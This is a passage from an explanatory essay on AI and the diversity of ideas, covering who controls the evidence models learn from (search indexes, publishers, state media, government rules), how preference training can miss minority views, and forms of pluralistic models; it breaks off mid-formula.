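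However, diversity didn't fall in every case. Over the whole year, moral, political and religious concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4 but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Qiu and colleagues included all subjects, diversity fell for both models. They suggest diversity sometimes rose because people learned to use the models for more purposes, which would work against any narrowing caused by the feedback loop.

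The timing of the declines fits a feedback loop but doesn't establish that one caused them. A new version might also be better at certain tasks, refuse different requests or attract different users, and any of these could change what people write about. Qiu and colleagues argue that such influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend points to the new version. Even if they are right, we wouldn't know which feature of the new version was responsible, or whether training on users' earlier messages contributed. There were also only three switches between versions, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap.

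People's messages to a chatbot may also differ from what they believe or write elsewhere. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion might be discussing it more with friends. The study has no comparison group of people who didn't use the models. Everyone in it used models from one company, so it can't show whether access to other companies' models would have made a difference. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that changes the answers some people see.

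## What if one party controls the evidence that every model uses?

When people and models learn from the same pool of text, ideas can disappear without anyone intending it. But a government, search company or publisher may also be able to decide what enters the pool. Because models that share a source tend to make the same mistakes, whoever controls that source can choose which mistakes they have in common.

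*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found examples of both. The researchers had nine models from five families rewrite social media posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. Models from different families tended to shift the posts in the same direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers think this may be because the models trained on much of the same internet text. They also studied a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. On abortion, Grok gave supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to one guideline that X had written.

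They don't show that X intended the bias, but X can change the guideline at any time. The guideline affects only Grok, so people who dislike it can use another assistant. Switching wouldn't help if someone controlled the evidence behind every assistant.

### What no number of models can recover

Let S be the truth about some question, M₁ to Mₙ the models, and E everything that reaches them through an evidence channel. If the models learn about S only through E, then

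I(S; M₁, …, Mₙ) ≤ I(S; E)

Here I(S; E) is the mutual information between S and E, which measures how much knowing E reduces uncertainty about S. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The left side is how much someone could learn about S by consulting all the models together. It can't exceed the information about S that the channel carried, however many models there are and however well they reason.

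Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug has a dangerous side effect. If it does, 5% of articles about the drug report it, and if it doesn't, none do. With thousands of articles, a model trained on all of them can distinguish the two cases, so I(S; E) is almost exactly 1 bit. Now suppose someone deletes every article that reports the side effect. If nobody knows how many articles there were originally, the rest look the same whether or not the drug is dangerous, and I(S; E) falls to 0. A hundred models trained on those articles provide no more information about the side effect than one does. Their answers could still differ on many other topics, because 95% of the text is intact.

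Suppose that one model can also use a library that saved 20 randomly chosen original articles before the deletion. If the side effect is real, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The saved articles provide about 0.43 bits of information about whether the side effect is real. With 100 saved articles, the chance rises to 99% and the information to 0.97 bits.

One independent source of evidence can therefore help more than any number of extra models that share the controlled evidence, but only if people recognise that it is independent. If nine models classify the drug as safe from the controlled evidence and a tenth identifies the side effect from independent evidence, a majority vote gives the wrong answer because it counts the nine as separate sources when they all rely on the same one.

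The effect also depends on whether the models' developers know about the deletion. A model that treats the articles as complete will rate the drug as almost certainly safe, because thousands of articles contain no warning. A model that accounts for the deletion should still put the probability that the drug is safe at 50%. So disclosing a filter can prevent false confidence, though it can't restore what the filter removed.

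In practice, one party rarely controls every source of evidence. A finding deleted from one source may survive in another language, a private archive or a model trained on older text. A party has less influence when more models can use sources it doesn't control.

### Search indexes

To search the web, an assistant needs an index, which is a database of web pages, and a way to rank the pages. Google has about 90% of the EU search market, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The European Commission argues that no rival collects comparable data on what people search for and click on. Google decides which pages come first in its results, but it doesn't control the evidence every model uses, because Microsoft and Brave have their own indexes, and a page that ranks badly on Google may still be in a model's training text.

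In the case over Google's search monopoly, the US court that restricted contracts for the Gemini app also ordered Google to help qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google must give them data from its web index and data on how people use its search engine, so that they can improve their own products. It must also license its search results to them for five years, to help them compete while they develop their own search technology.

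These two remedies could affect diversity differently. A company that shows Google's results adds another product but no new evidence. A company that uses Google's data to build its own index could eventually rank pages differently and become an independent channel. Lawyers for the government warned of "a world of Google clones", and the court refused to let Google require competitors to copy its results page. The court thought five years would be long enough for competitors to become independent, noting that Brave needed only about two to rely entirely on its own index.

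The help has limits. AI companies are not allowed to train models on the results they license. The judgment covers searches by people in the United States and excludes "synthetic queries", which might include searches that an assistant writes for itself. Competitors can use Google's results for at most 40% of queries in the first year, and this share is meant to decline (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays*). The search data will also go out of date, because Google has to provide only a one-time snapshot (Business Standard, *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*).

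Competitors have had to wait for even these limited remedies. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, almost a year after the judgment, the judge was concerned that preparations were dragging on. In November, the committee overseeing the remedies told the judge that AI companies could receive Google's results while Google blocked "grounding", which means basing a model's answer on documents it has retrieved (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). An assistant might therefore be able to display Google's results but not use them in its own answer. The case is also under appeal, with arguments due in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

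The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share anonymised search data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended in July 2026 with a decision on how Google must do this. Companies whose chatbots offer search are among those eligible to receive the data. Google's first offer had excluded chatbots and removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Unique queries are the most likely to reveal what small groups want to know, but also the most likely to identify someone. According to PPC Land, the final decision gives competitors much more detailed data and uses contracts and audits to limit what they can do with it.

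Sharing this data could still leave search engines quite similar. People can click only on the pages they are shown, so Google's click data partly reflects Google's rankings. A competitor that learns from those clicks may rank pages in much the same way.

### Publishers' text

News organisations, academic publishers and other website owners can try to control whether AI developers use their text. Many block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and some sell licences. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission and later licensed them to Amazon. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

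No publisher controls more than a small part of the evidence, and a publisher that blocks access to its text affects only developers who respect the block or can't evade it. Licensing favours large developers who can afford it. Their models could become more different if each developer licensed text from different publishers. But if they all license from the same few publishers, text from smaller ones may be missing from every leading model.

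Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that high-quality publishers are making their text harder to access, while state-owned outlets often let everyone read theirs for free. This can raise the state's share of the available text even if it publishes nothing new. For example, if state outlets produce 10% of the text about a country's president and other publishers withdraw half of theirs, the state's share rises to about 18%.

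### State media in training text

Waight and colleagues investigated whether governments already influence models in this way. They began with China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripted articles to print. They compared about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the articles, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution.

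Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the text.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra pre-training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news about the same topics had a weaker effect, as did ordinary web text, so the result isn't just due to training on Chinese news. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, and the extra training consisted entirely of these articles. The same articles would probably have less effect as a small part of a much larger training set.

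Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that raters couldn't tell which was which. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions.

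Waight and colleagues then studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. In countries with little press freedom, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In those with the most press freedom, the language made little difference or the local answers were slightly less favourable. They found the same pattern when they tested the newest models at the time of publication.

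This is a correlation, and it could have other explanations. For example, people might sincerely write more favourably about their government in their own language than foreigners do in English. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole.

If Waight and colleagues are right, a government can influence models made by foreign companies it doesn't regulate. But the influence varies by language. Someone who reads both Chinese and English can repeat a question in English and get an answer that draws more on other evidence. Someone who reads only Turkmen can't, and switching to another company's model may not help if it learned from the same Turkmen text. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of text with consistent phrasing, in a language that is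 rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

### Government rules for models

Governments can also regulate the models themselves. China's rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or the government's authority. According to *Position*, Chinese companies filter their training text for forbidden keywords, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a dataset of approved text. The regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the party.

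The rules apply to companies that offer AI models to the public in China. A user there who switches from DeepSeek to Baidu's Ernie Bot will probably find that neither will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The rules don't bind foreign companies that offer models elsewhere, but developers who build on Chinese models or train on their answers may end up with some of the same omissions in their own models.

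The United States has a narrower rule. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order says developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour.

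This order applies only to companies that sell models to the federal government, and they could make a separate version for the government. But maintaining two versions costs money, so some may change the model that everyone uses. If Fisher and colleagues are right that no model can be politically neutral, the order also lets officials decide which slant counts as neutral. It regulates the answers of some companies' models but doesn't restrict the underlying evidence, so other developers can still use it. The Chinese rules go further because they restrict both the training text and the answers.

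### Why more outlets make censorship expensive

Besley and Prat (2006) studied when governments can buy the media's silence in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*. In their model, several news outlets have discovered the same scandal, and the government can pay them not to report it. If all the others keep quiet, an outlet that publishes the story gets the whole audience. The government therefore has to offer every outlet as much as it would earn from an exclusive:

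cost of silence = n × a × τ

Here *n* is the number of outlets, *a* is the value of an exclusive, and τ is how much the government must spend to give an outlet a benefit worth $1. If an exclusive is worth $10 million, τ is 1, and the government would pay up to $45 million to hide the scandal, it can silence at most four outlets.

The same reasoning suggests that a government would find it harder to capture ten AI developers than two, but it assumes that every outlet already knows about the scandal. If all the outlets depend on one news agency, the government only has to pay that agency to stay silent, however many outlets there are. No outlet is tempted to break the silence, because none of them has the story. In the same way, whoever deleted the articles about the drug misled a hundred models as easily as one. This would have been harder if the models had received their evidence through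 more independent channels.

Competition between developers might still create new channels for evidence. A developer has a reason to license an archive or build an index if evidence its rivals lack would attract users, which can happen only if users notice the difference.

Besley and Prat's argument also applies only to hiding true stories. Having more outlets makes a scandal harder to hide, because a government has to silence all of them. But it also gives people more places to plant a lie, and one outlet is enough to spread it.

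### The case for central curation

McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, which rates news websites, warns in a quote published by Tech Policy Press that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Developers could defend themselves better by sharing what they find. For example, a shared database of scripted articles would let them detect copies on ordinary websites, which a list of government websites would miss.

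Developers can share information without all using the same filter. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of true but unusual findings and misses 10% of planted lies. If three models share this filter, a given finding has a 5% chance of disappearing from all of them, and a given lie has a 10% chance of reaching all of them. If each developer uses its own filter with the same error rates, and the filters' errors are independent, the chance that all three models lose the finding falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one receives the lie rises to 27%.

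Someone who uses only one model is equally likely to encounter the lie either way, but with separate filters, another model can usually contradict it. In practice, the filters' errors would probably overlap, especially if developers used similar software, so the advantage would be smaller.

This reasoning doesn't work for information that is dangerous in anyone's hands. If the aim is to keep instructions for a biological weapon out of every model, one developer with a weak filter is enough to defeat it. A filter that covers every channel would protect people for the same reason that it can censor them, because no number of models could recover what it removed. (Models might still work out the instructions from the remaining text, in which case the filter didn't remove all the relevant information.)

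Developers also filter out duplicates, personal data and low-quality pages for their own reasons, without needing a central authority. Influence from an official institution isn't always bad, either. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health information about vaccine schedules affects models' answers. Parents who ask when to vaccinate a child may well be better off with an answer based on their own country's schedule.

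A curator who can remove weapon instructions can remove a dissenting finding in the same way. *Position* warns that governments could broaden the definition of harmful content, perhaps in the name of national security. It would be safer to limit central filtering to a few narrow categories and let outsiders inspect samples of what it removes. Even then, only trusted inspectors could see the most dangerous material, so the public would have to rely on their judgment.

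### Open indexes and archives

Many developers use Common Crawl, so its gaps can affect many models at once, as gaps in a source controlled by one party could. But anyone can examine Common Crawl, so Waight and colleagues could measure how much Chinese state text was in CulturaX, a dataset built from it. They couldn't do the same for the private training data behind ChatGPT or Claude.

Archives such as the Internet Archive keep dated copies of web pages, so people can recover deleted pages or passages. They serve as the library in the drug example. How much they need to store depends on how rare the missing evidence is. A random sample of 100 articles will almost certainly include a finding that appears in 5% of them, but it will miss one that appears in 1 in 10,000 about 99% of the time. To preserve rare material, an archive has to store nearly everything or search specifically for that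 material.

Archives can't help if censorship stops people from publishing. Publishers who block AI crawlers may also block archives, since developers could otherwise get the same text there. As a compromise, archives could keep copies for researchers and auditors without letting developers train on them. Researchers and auditors could then detect deletions, although models still wouldn't learn from the deleted text.

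Open indexes could give assistants an alternative to Google's and Microsoft's rankings if someone pays to keep the indexes up to date. An open index that only copied Google's rankings would be cheaper, but it wouldn't add an independent source. An index would be more useful if it collected pages independently and let each developer choose how to rank them, because a page that one developer ranked low could still come first with another.

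Users also need to know which models draw on different evidence. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* suggests recording which model each AI agent runs on so that people can identify shared errors. It also suggests choosing reviewers from different model families. Developers could similarly disclose which search index an assistant uses and which large archives its model trained on. Someone checking the drug's safety could then look for an assistant that uses different evidence, instead of another company's assistant that searches the same index.

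## Can minority views survive if developers cannot see them?

A minority view can be missing from the evidence developers use even if nobody deletes it. Developers learn what people want from samples of users, ratings and feedback. Someone with an unusual view may not be in the sample, her ratings may have little effect on the average, or she may already have stopped using the product.

### Missing from the sample

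Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of users, and a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen users to rate answers. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody from the group. The developer needs about 3,000 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one member. If members of the group are half as likely as other users to agree to rate answers, the chance that a sample of 1,000 raters includes none of them rises to 61%.

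One dissenting rater in 1,000 is rarely enough for a developer to detect a minority view. If 1% of raters click the wrong button, about ten will choose an answer they didn't want, and the developer can't tell the one real dissenter from them.

Small groups are easier to miss in panels of raters and audits than in records of use. On a service with 100 million users, a group of 0.1% has 100,000 members, so the developer may have many of their conversations without looking for them. A developer who knows about the group can recruit extra raters from it, as pollsters do, but can't do this for a group nobody has thought of. Extra raters also wouldn't fix gaps in the training text, where English sources often outweigh local ones.

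### Two towns with the same votes

Suppose people in two towns choose between answers A and B, and each person votes once, anonymously. In the first town, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the second, half the people always want A and half always want B. Both votes come out 50/50, however many people take part. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no test based only on such votes can reliably tell the two cases apart. The difference matters because a developer could give everyone in the first town the same answer, but doing this in the second town would give half the people an answer they don't want.

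Asking each person the same question twice separates the cases. In the first town, a person's two answers differ half the time, and in the second they never do. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement between people is

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person's two answers disagree)

This gives 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the first town and 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 for the second.

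Repeating the question doesn't explain why someone's answers vary. They might like both answers equally or think that neither makes sense. Letting people abstain shows how many would rather not choose, so a developer needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to measure how common each reason is.

Asking everyone the same question twice can also help distinguish a lone dissenter in a large panel from someone who answered by mistake. Suppose 0.1% of people always want B and everyone else always wants A. If 3,000 people answer twice, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them chooses B both times. If everyone instead wants A but chooses B by mistake 0.1% of the time, the chance that anyone chooses B twice is 0.3%.

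These calculations assume that a person's second answer depends on their preferences and on chance, but not on their first answer. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data that fit their assumptions, so we don't know how well it works with people.

### When a few people care a lot

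*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the training data. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. The developer asks students whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of the students are well off and would rather hear about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

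Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but students would vote four to one against mentioning the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count:

Borda count of answer a = average, over all answers b, of the chance that a rater prefers a to b

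This measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they gain from it. *The Sign Estimator* similarly argues that the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is usually right when hidden context affects all answers to a similar degree, so the risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

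One proposed way to detect hidden context is to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, it will win about half its comparisons against both weak and strong rivals. No single score fits that pattern, so the method assigns a wide range.

They tested this on a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. So a developer can sometimes detect a disagreement without knowing which raters are on which side. But the method doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement, and a test with two equal halves doesn't show that it would detect a group making up 0.1% of raters.

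### Why a third option helps

This method can also miss a large disagreement. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes a population in which half the people want exactly the opposite of what the other half want. Every pair of answers then gets a 50/50 vote, just as it would if nobody had a preference. The paper proposes letting each person choose among three answers instead of two.

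To see why this works, suppose the answers are formal (+1), neutral (0) and casual (−1), and people choose each answer with

probability ∝ exp(β × formality)

where β is how much a person likes formality. Someone with a β of 2 chooses the formal answer 87% of the time, the neutral one 12% and the casual one 2%. For someone with a β of −2, the first and last figures swap. If the population is half of each, 44% of votes go to the formal answer, 12% to the neutral one and 44% to the casual one. If nobody cared, each would get a third. The neutral answer's low share gives away the split, even though each person voted only once.

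Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that, with unlimited raters, one choice among three options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly finds that choices among three options, unlike choices between two, reveal which preferences go together.

The theorem requires that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features of the answers, that the answers vary enough in those features, that the questions people get are unrelated to their preferences, and that extreme preferences are rare enough. The first requirement is a problem for minorities, because a developer who has never thought about how to address an elder politely in Welsh won't include that as a feature.

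Having raters choose among three answers instead of two brought a modest practical gain in a test with simulated raters, 30% of whom had one personality and 30% its exact opposite. Each rater made one choice, and models trained on these choices predicted which answers each personality would prefer. For the two opposite personalities, the predictions were right 52% and 55% of the time with two answers, and 58% of the time for both with three. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models trained on plenty of data with each rater's personality labelled were right 76% to 77% of the time.

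Developers could instead ask each person many varied questions, but the number needed grows with the number of features. They could also record how long people take to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which people decide faster when they care more, so quick votes count for more than slow ones. The low-income students' votes for the Pell Grant would then carry more weight.

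However, this method recovers only the population's average preference, which is zero in both towns above. Its basic version also assumes that everyone needs equally strong evidence before deciding and that response times include only the time spent deciding. Someone who reads slowly in a second language could therefore seem not to care much, although Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for such differences.

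| What the developer collects | What it can reveal | Must it link a person's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The same question asked twice | Lasting disagreement | Yes, two answers |
| An option to abstain | How many people would rather not choose | No |
| One choice among three answers | The distribution of preferences, if the theorem's conditions hold | No |
| Many varied choices per person | Each person's preferences | Yes, many answers |
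| Response times | The average preference, including its strength | No |

### Groups that leave

Even a perfect survey of current users misses the people who have left. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a single service that keeps retraining on whoever still uses it. The expected number of users from group *k* changes as follows:

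λₖ(next round) = λₖ(this round) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the number of users from the group, Rₖ is their average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction who stay at that loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

In the earlier example, group A wants the answer 0 and makes up 80% of newcomers, while group B wants the answer 1 and makes up the other 20%. Suppose the fraction of each group that leaves equals its loss. The service starts by answering 0.2, so 4% of A and 64% of B leave. After three rounds of retraining, B's share of users has fallen from 20% to 8% and its loss has risen from 0.64 to 0.85, even though new members of B keep arriving.

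This can happen even to a group that doesn't start out small. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds there was almost no data from the other.

Their remedy is to train the model for the least favourable mix of its current users, instead of the actual mix. This gives more weight to examples the model handles badly, whoever they come from. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only how small a group it wants to protect. To protect a group with a share of α, it has to consider every mix within a distance of

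(1 / α − 1)²

from the actual data. The distance is 16 for a group of 20% and almost a million for a group of 0.1%. With a limit that loose, a few mistaken or malicious ratings could influence training as much as a real minority does.

Hashimoto and colleagues report that their method made minority users more satisfied with a program that completes sentences. With groups A and B, the method would choose the answer 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25. More of group B would stay, but neither group would get the answer it wants. The method also can't give more weight to people who have already disappeared from the data.

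Later researchers have continued to look for ways to protect groups without using demographic labels, as in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). A bigger change came when researchers modeled several services at once, so that a group that leaves one service can join and influence another. The group then becomes less visible to the first developer and more visible to a rival. But if its members stop using AI altogether, no developer can see them.

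### No box to tick

Collecting more data won't help preserve a minority view if the data format has no way to record it. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls one version of this problem "ontological flattening". It happens when a developer turns a contested or local idea into a fixed category, treats the category as neutral, and gives the people affected no real way to challenge it.

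Mushkani illustrates this with three projects about cities. In the first, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and safety. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images, and the majority judgments became training targets for an image generator. People preferred the trained generator's images to the original's more often than the reverse, but they often favoured neither. A neutral answer might mean that two images are equally good or that neither shows what matters, and a training target that records only a winner loses this information.

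In the second project, a model learned to rate the inclusivity of streets from ratings of 60 locations, and then rated about 45,000 street images. The participants associated inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, among other things, but the model could use only what was visible in the images. A photograph can show a ramp outside a shop, but not whether the staff welcome the people who use it.

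In the third, 12 people labelled 100 scenes so researchers could test seven models. On some questions, the participants disagreed more than they would have by chance. A model's score on such a question is a poor measure of its accuracy, because there was no agreed answer to match.

These projects are Mushkani's own earlier work, chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. All AI systems have to simplify, and Mushkani accepts this when developers explain their categories, keep a record of dissent and let people appeal. Asking people twice would reveal that they disagree about a category, but they could replace the category only if they were able to change the form.

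### What the AI Pluralism Index measures

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI developers on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. The index counts only practices that outsiders can check in public documents or independent evaluations. For example, a public consultation earns credit if the developer publishes how it responded to the comments. A language counts if the developer has translated at least three of the interface, help pages, policies and appeals process.

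In the pilot, which used evidence collected up to September 2025, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.20. These scores count only the indicators with public evidence, about 40% of them for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If the gaps were spread evenly across the four areas, OpenAI's full score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. So we can learn more from the pilot about how much the companies publish than about which one is more pluralistic.

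The index doesn't test what the models write. A company could consult people all over the world and still release a model that answers "oak" whenever someone asks it to name a tree. To find out whether a minority's views survive in a model, an auditor would also have to test its answers, preferably with the help of people who hold those views.

### The risks of being seen

The main objection to making minorities visible is that others can use the information against them. Data that help a developer serve gay users in a country that criminalises homosexuality could also help the police find them. A company that learns what members of a religious minority worry about could use those worries to sell them things. Even information that names nobody can do harm. Mushkani warns that maps showing how inclusive streets seem could stigmatise whole neighbourhoods.

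Developers can reduce this risk by collecting less data. To offer an answer that a minority wants, they need to know that some people want it, but not who those people are. Letting people choose anonymously among three answers may be enough. Asking people twice requires linking each person's two choices, but the developer can delete the link after calculating how often people changed their minds.

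Another approach is to add random errors to people's answers. Suppose each person reports truthfully whether they belong to a group with probability 3/4, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Nobody can be sure from a single "yes" that the person belongs to it, but the developer can still estimate the group's share *p*, because

share who answer "yes" = 0.25 + 0.5p

For a group of 10%, this is 30% instead of 25%, a difference the developer can detect with about 300 answers. For a group of 0.1%, it is 25.05%, and the developer needs about three million answers. Large minorities therefore remain detectable with few answers under this protection, but the smallest ones can become almost invisible again. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) is part of the research on how to train fair models while keeping group membership private.

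Some views can survive without developers seeing them. A family can pass on a dialect at home, and a community may want to keep a ceremony out of AI models so that outsiders can't ask the models about it. A model may also have learned a rare view from its training text without anyone having counted the people who hold it. But a developer who doesn't know about a view has no reason to check whether the model can still produce it, and may not notice if a new version can't.

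### Who should hold the data?

Developers can use data about minorities to improve their models, but they can also use the data commercially, and governments may be able to demand it. A government agency could compare several developers, but some minorities fear their government most. An independent auditor could make the same comparison and publish only the totals, as long as the law protects its records.

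Communities could also hold the data themselves. For example, a Welsh-language society could collect ratings and test questions from Welsh speakers. Developers would submit their models for testing and receive scores, but not the individual answers. The society could refuse a developer it didn't trust. Mushkani recommends similar control for the street maps, with community partners deciding what to publish and revise.

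This would work best for groups that already have organisations and money. Mushkani notes that consultation can become a burden, especially when nobody pays the participants. A society's leaders might overlook minorities among their own members, such as speakers of an unusual dialect. If the society lets developers train on its data, it may not be able to take the data back, because deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

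For each type of question, developers could also publish how many raters chose each answer, how many abstained, and how often raters changed their answers when asked again. Outsiders could then see when a developer had trained a model on the majority's answer even though, say, 10% of raters consistently preferred another.

Even disagreement rates can identify people in small groups. If a report shows that one of the twelve raters from a village disagreed with the rest, the neighbours may guess who it was. Leaving out figures for small groups would protect that person but hide the smallest groups. One compromise is to publish rates for larger groups and let an auditor or community organisation check those for smaller groups in private.

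## Could a single model that offers many viewpoints do the job instead?

A developer that knows which views people hold could teach all of those views to one model. Users could then ask for a second opinion in the same chat. This might reach more people than a choice of models does, since fewer than half of the users in Zou's survey relied on different assistants for different tasks.

### Three kinds of pluralism

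*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for one model to be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

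Suppose 60% of a country wants schools to teach in the national language, 30% want bilingual schools, and 10% want schools that teach in a minority language. An Overton model describes all three views to everyone. A steerable model argues for whichever one the user names, so it helps only people who know what to ask for. A distributional model picks one view at random, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%.

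The distributional model still expresses all three views, and their effective number is about 2.5. But if everyone asks once, only 46% of people get the view they already hold (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), and in the smallest group only 10% do. This kind of pluralism is better for simulating an opinion survey than for giving advice.

Each kind also requires the developer to make a contestable choice. The developer of an Overton model has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could survey people and drop answers with less than 5% support, but that would remove every view held by 0.1% of people and keep a conspiracy theory that 10% believe. Listing the theory beside a well-supported explanation could create a false balance,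 so Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has.

The developer of a steerable model decides which perspectives to allow, and may reduce a varied group to a stereotype. The developer of a distributional model has to choose which population's views the model should reflect. With a single pluralistic model, one developer makes these choices for everyone, but if there are several developers, a view that one leaves out can survive in another's model.

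### Telling users about other answers

Michal Shur-Ofry, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wants regulators to adopt a similar idea. In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (2023), she argues that language models can narrow people's view of the world even when their answers are accurate. When she asked ChatGPT about important people of the nineteenth century, its answers included Abraham Lincoln, Charles Darwin and Queen Victoria. When she asked for the best television series, it mostly named British and American hits.

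Transparency rules wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer could explain exactly why its model chose Lincoln and the user still wouldn't hear about anyone from Brazil. Shur-Ofry therefore proposes that AI systems show users several answers, or at least alert them that others exist. She calls this principle "multiplicity", although it concerns what users see rather than how many models there are.

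Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) describes ways to apply the principle. Developers could let users raise a model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, or notify them that other answers are possible. Schools could teach why models tend to give popular answers. The proposal also includes a market with several AI systems, so that people can get second opinions. Shur-Ofry thus treats a pluralistic model and a choice of models as complements.

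The temperature control looks like the weakest of these ideas because it helped little in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. Having a model list many answers and pick one at random worked much better. Two copies of one model using this method agreed less often than two different models answering normally. For simple requests like these, a better way of asking one model can add more variety than a second model.

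A notice would be easy to add, but Shur-Ofry's case studies examine ChatGPT's answers, so they don't show whether users would act on it. People would probably learn to ignore a notice that also appeared on questions with one right answer, such as what the capital of France is. It would be more useful on questions with several valid answers.

### One model in several roles

A steerable model has to keep different perspectives apart. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested this with 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values. In the main test, AI agents running on the same model answered as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The researchers measured how far apart two sets of answers were with

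distance = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

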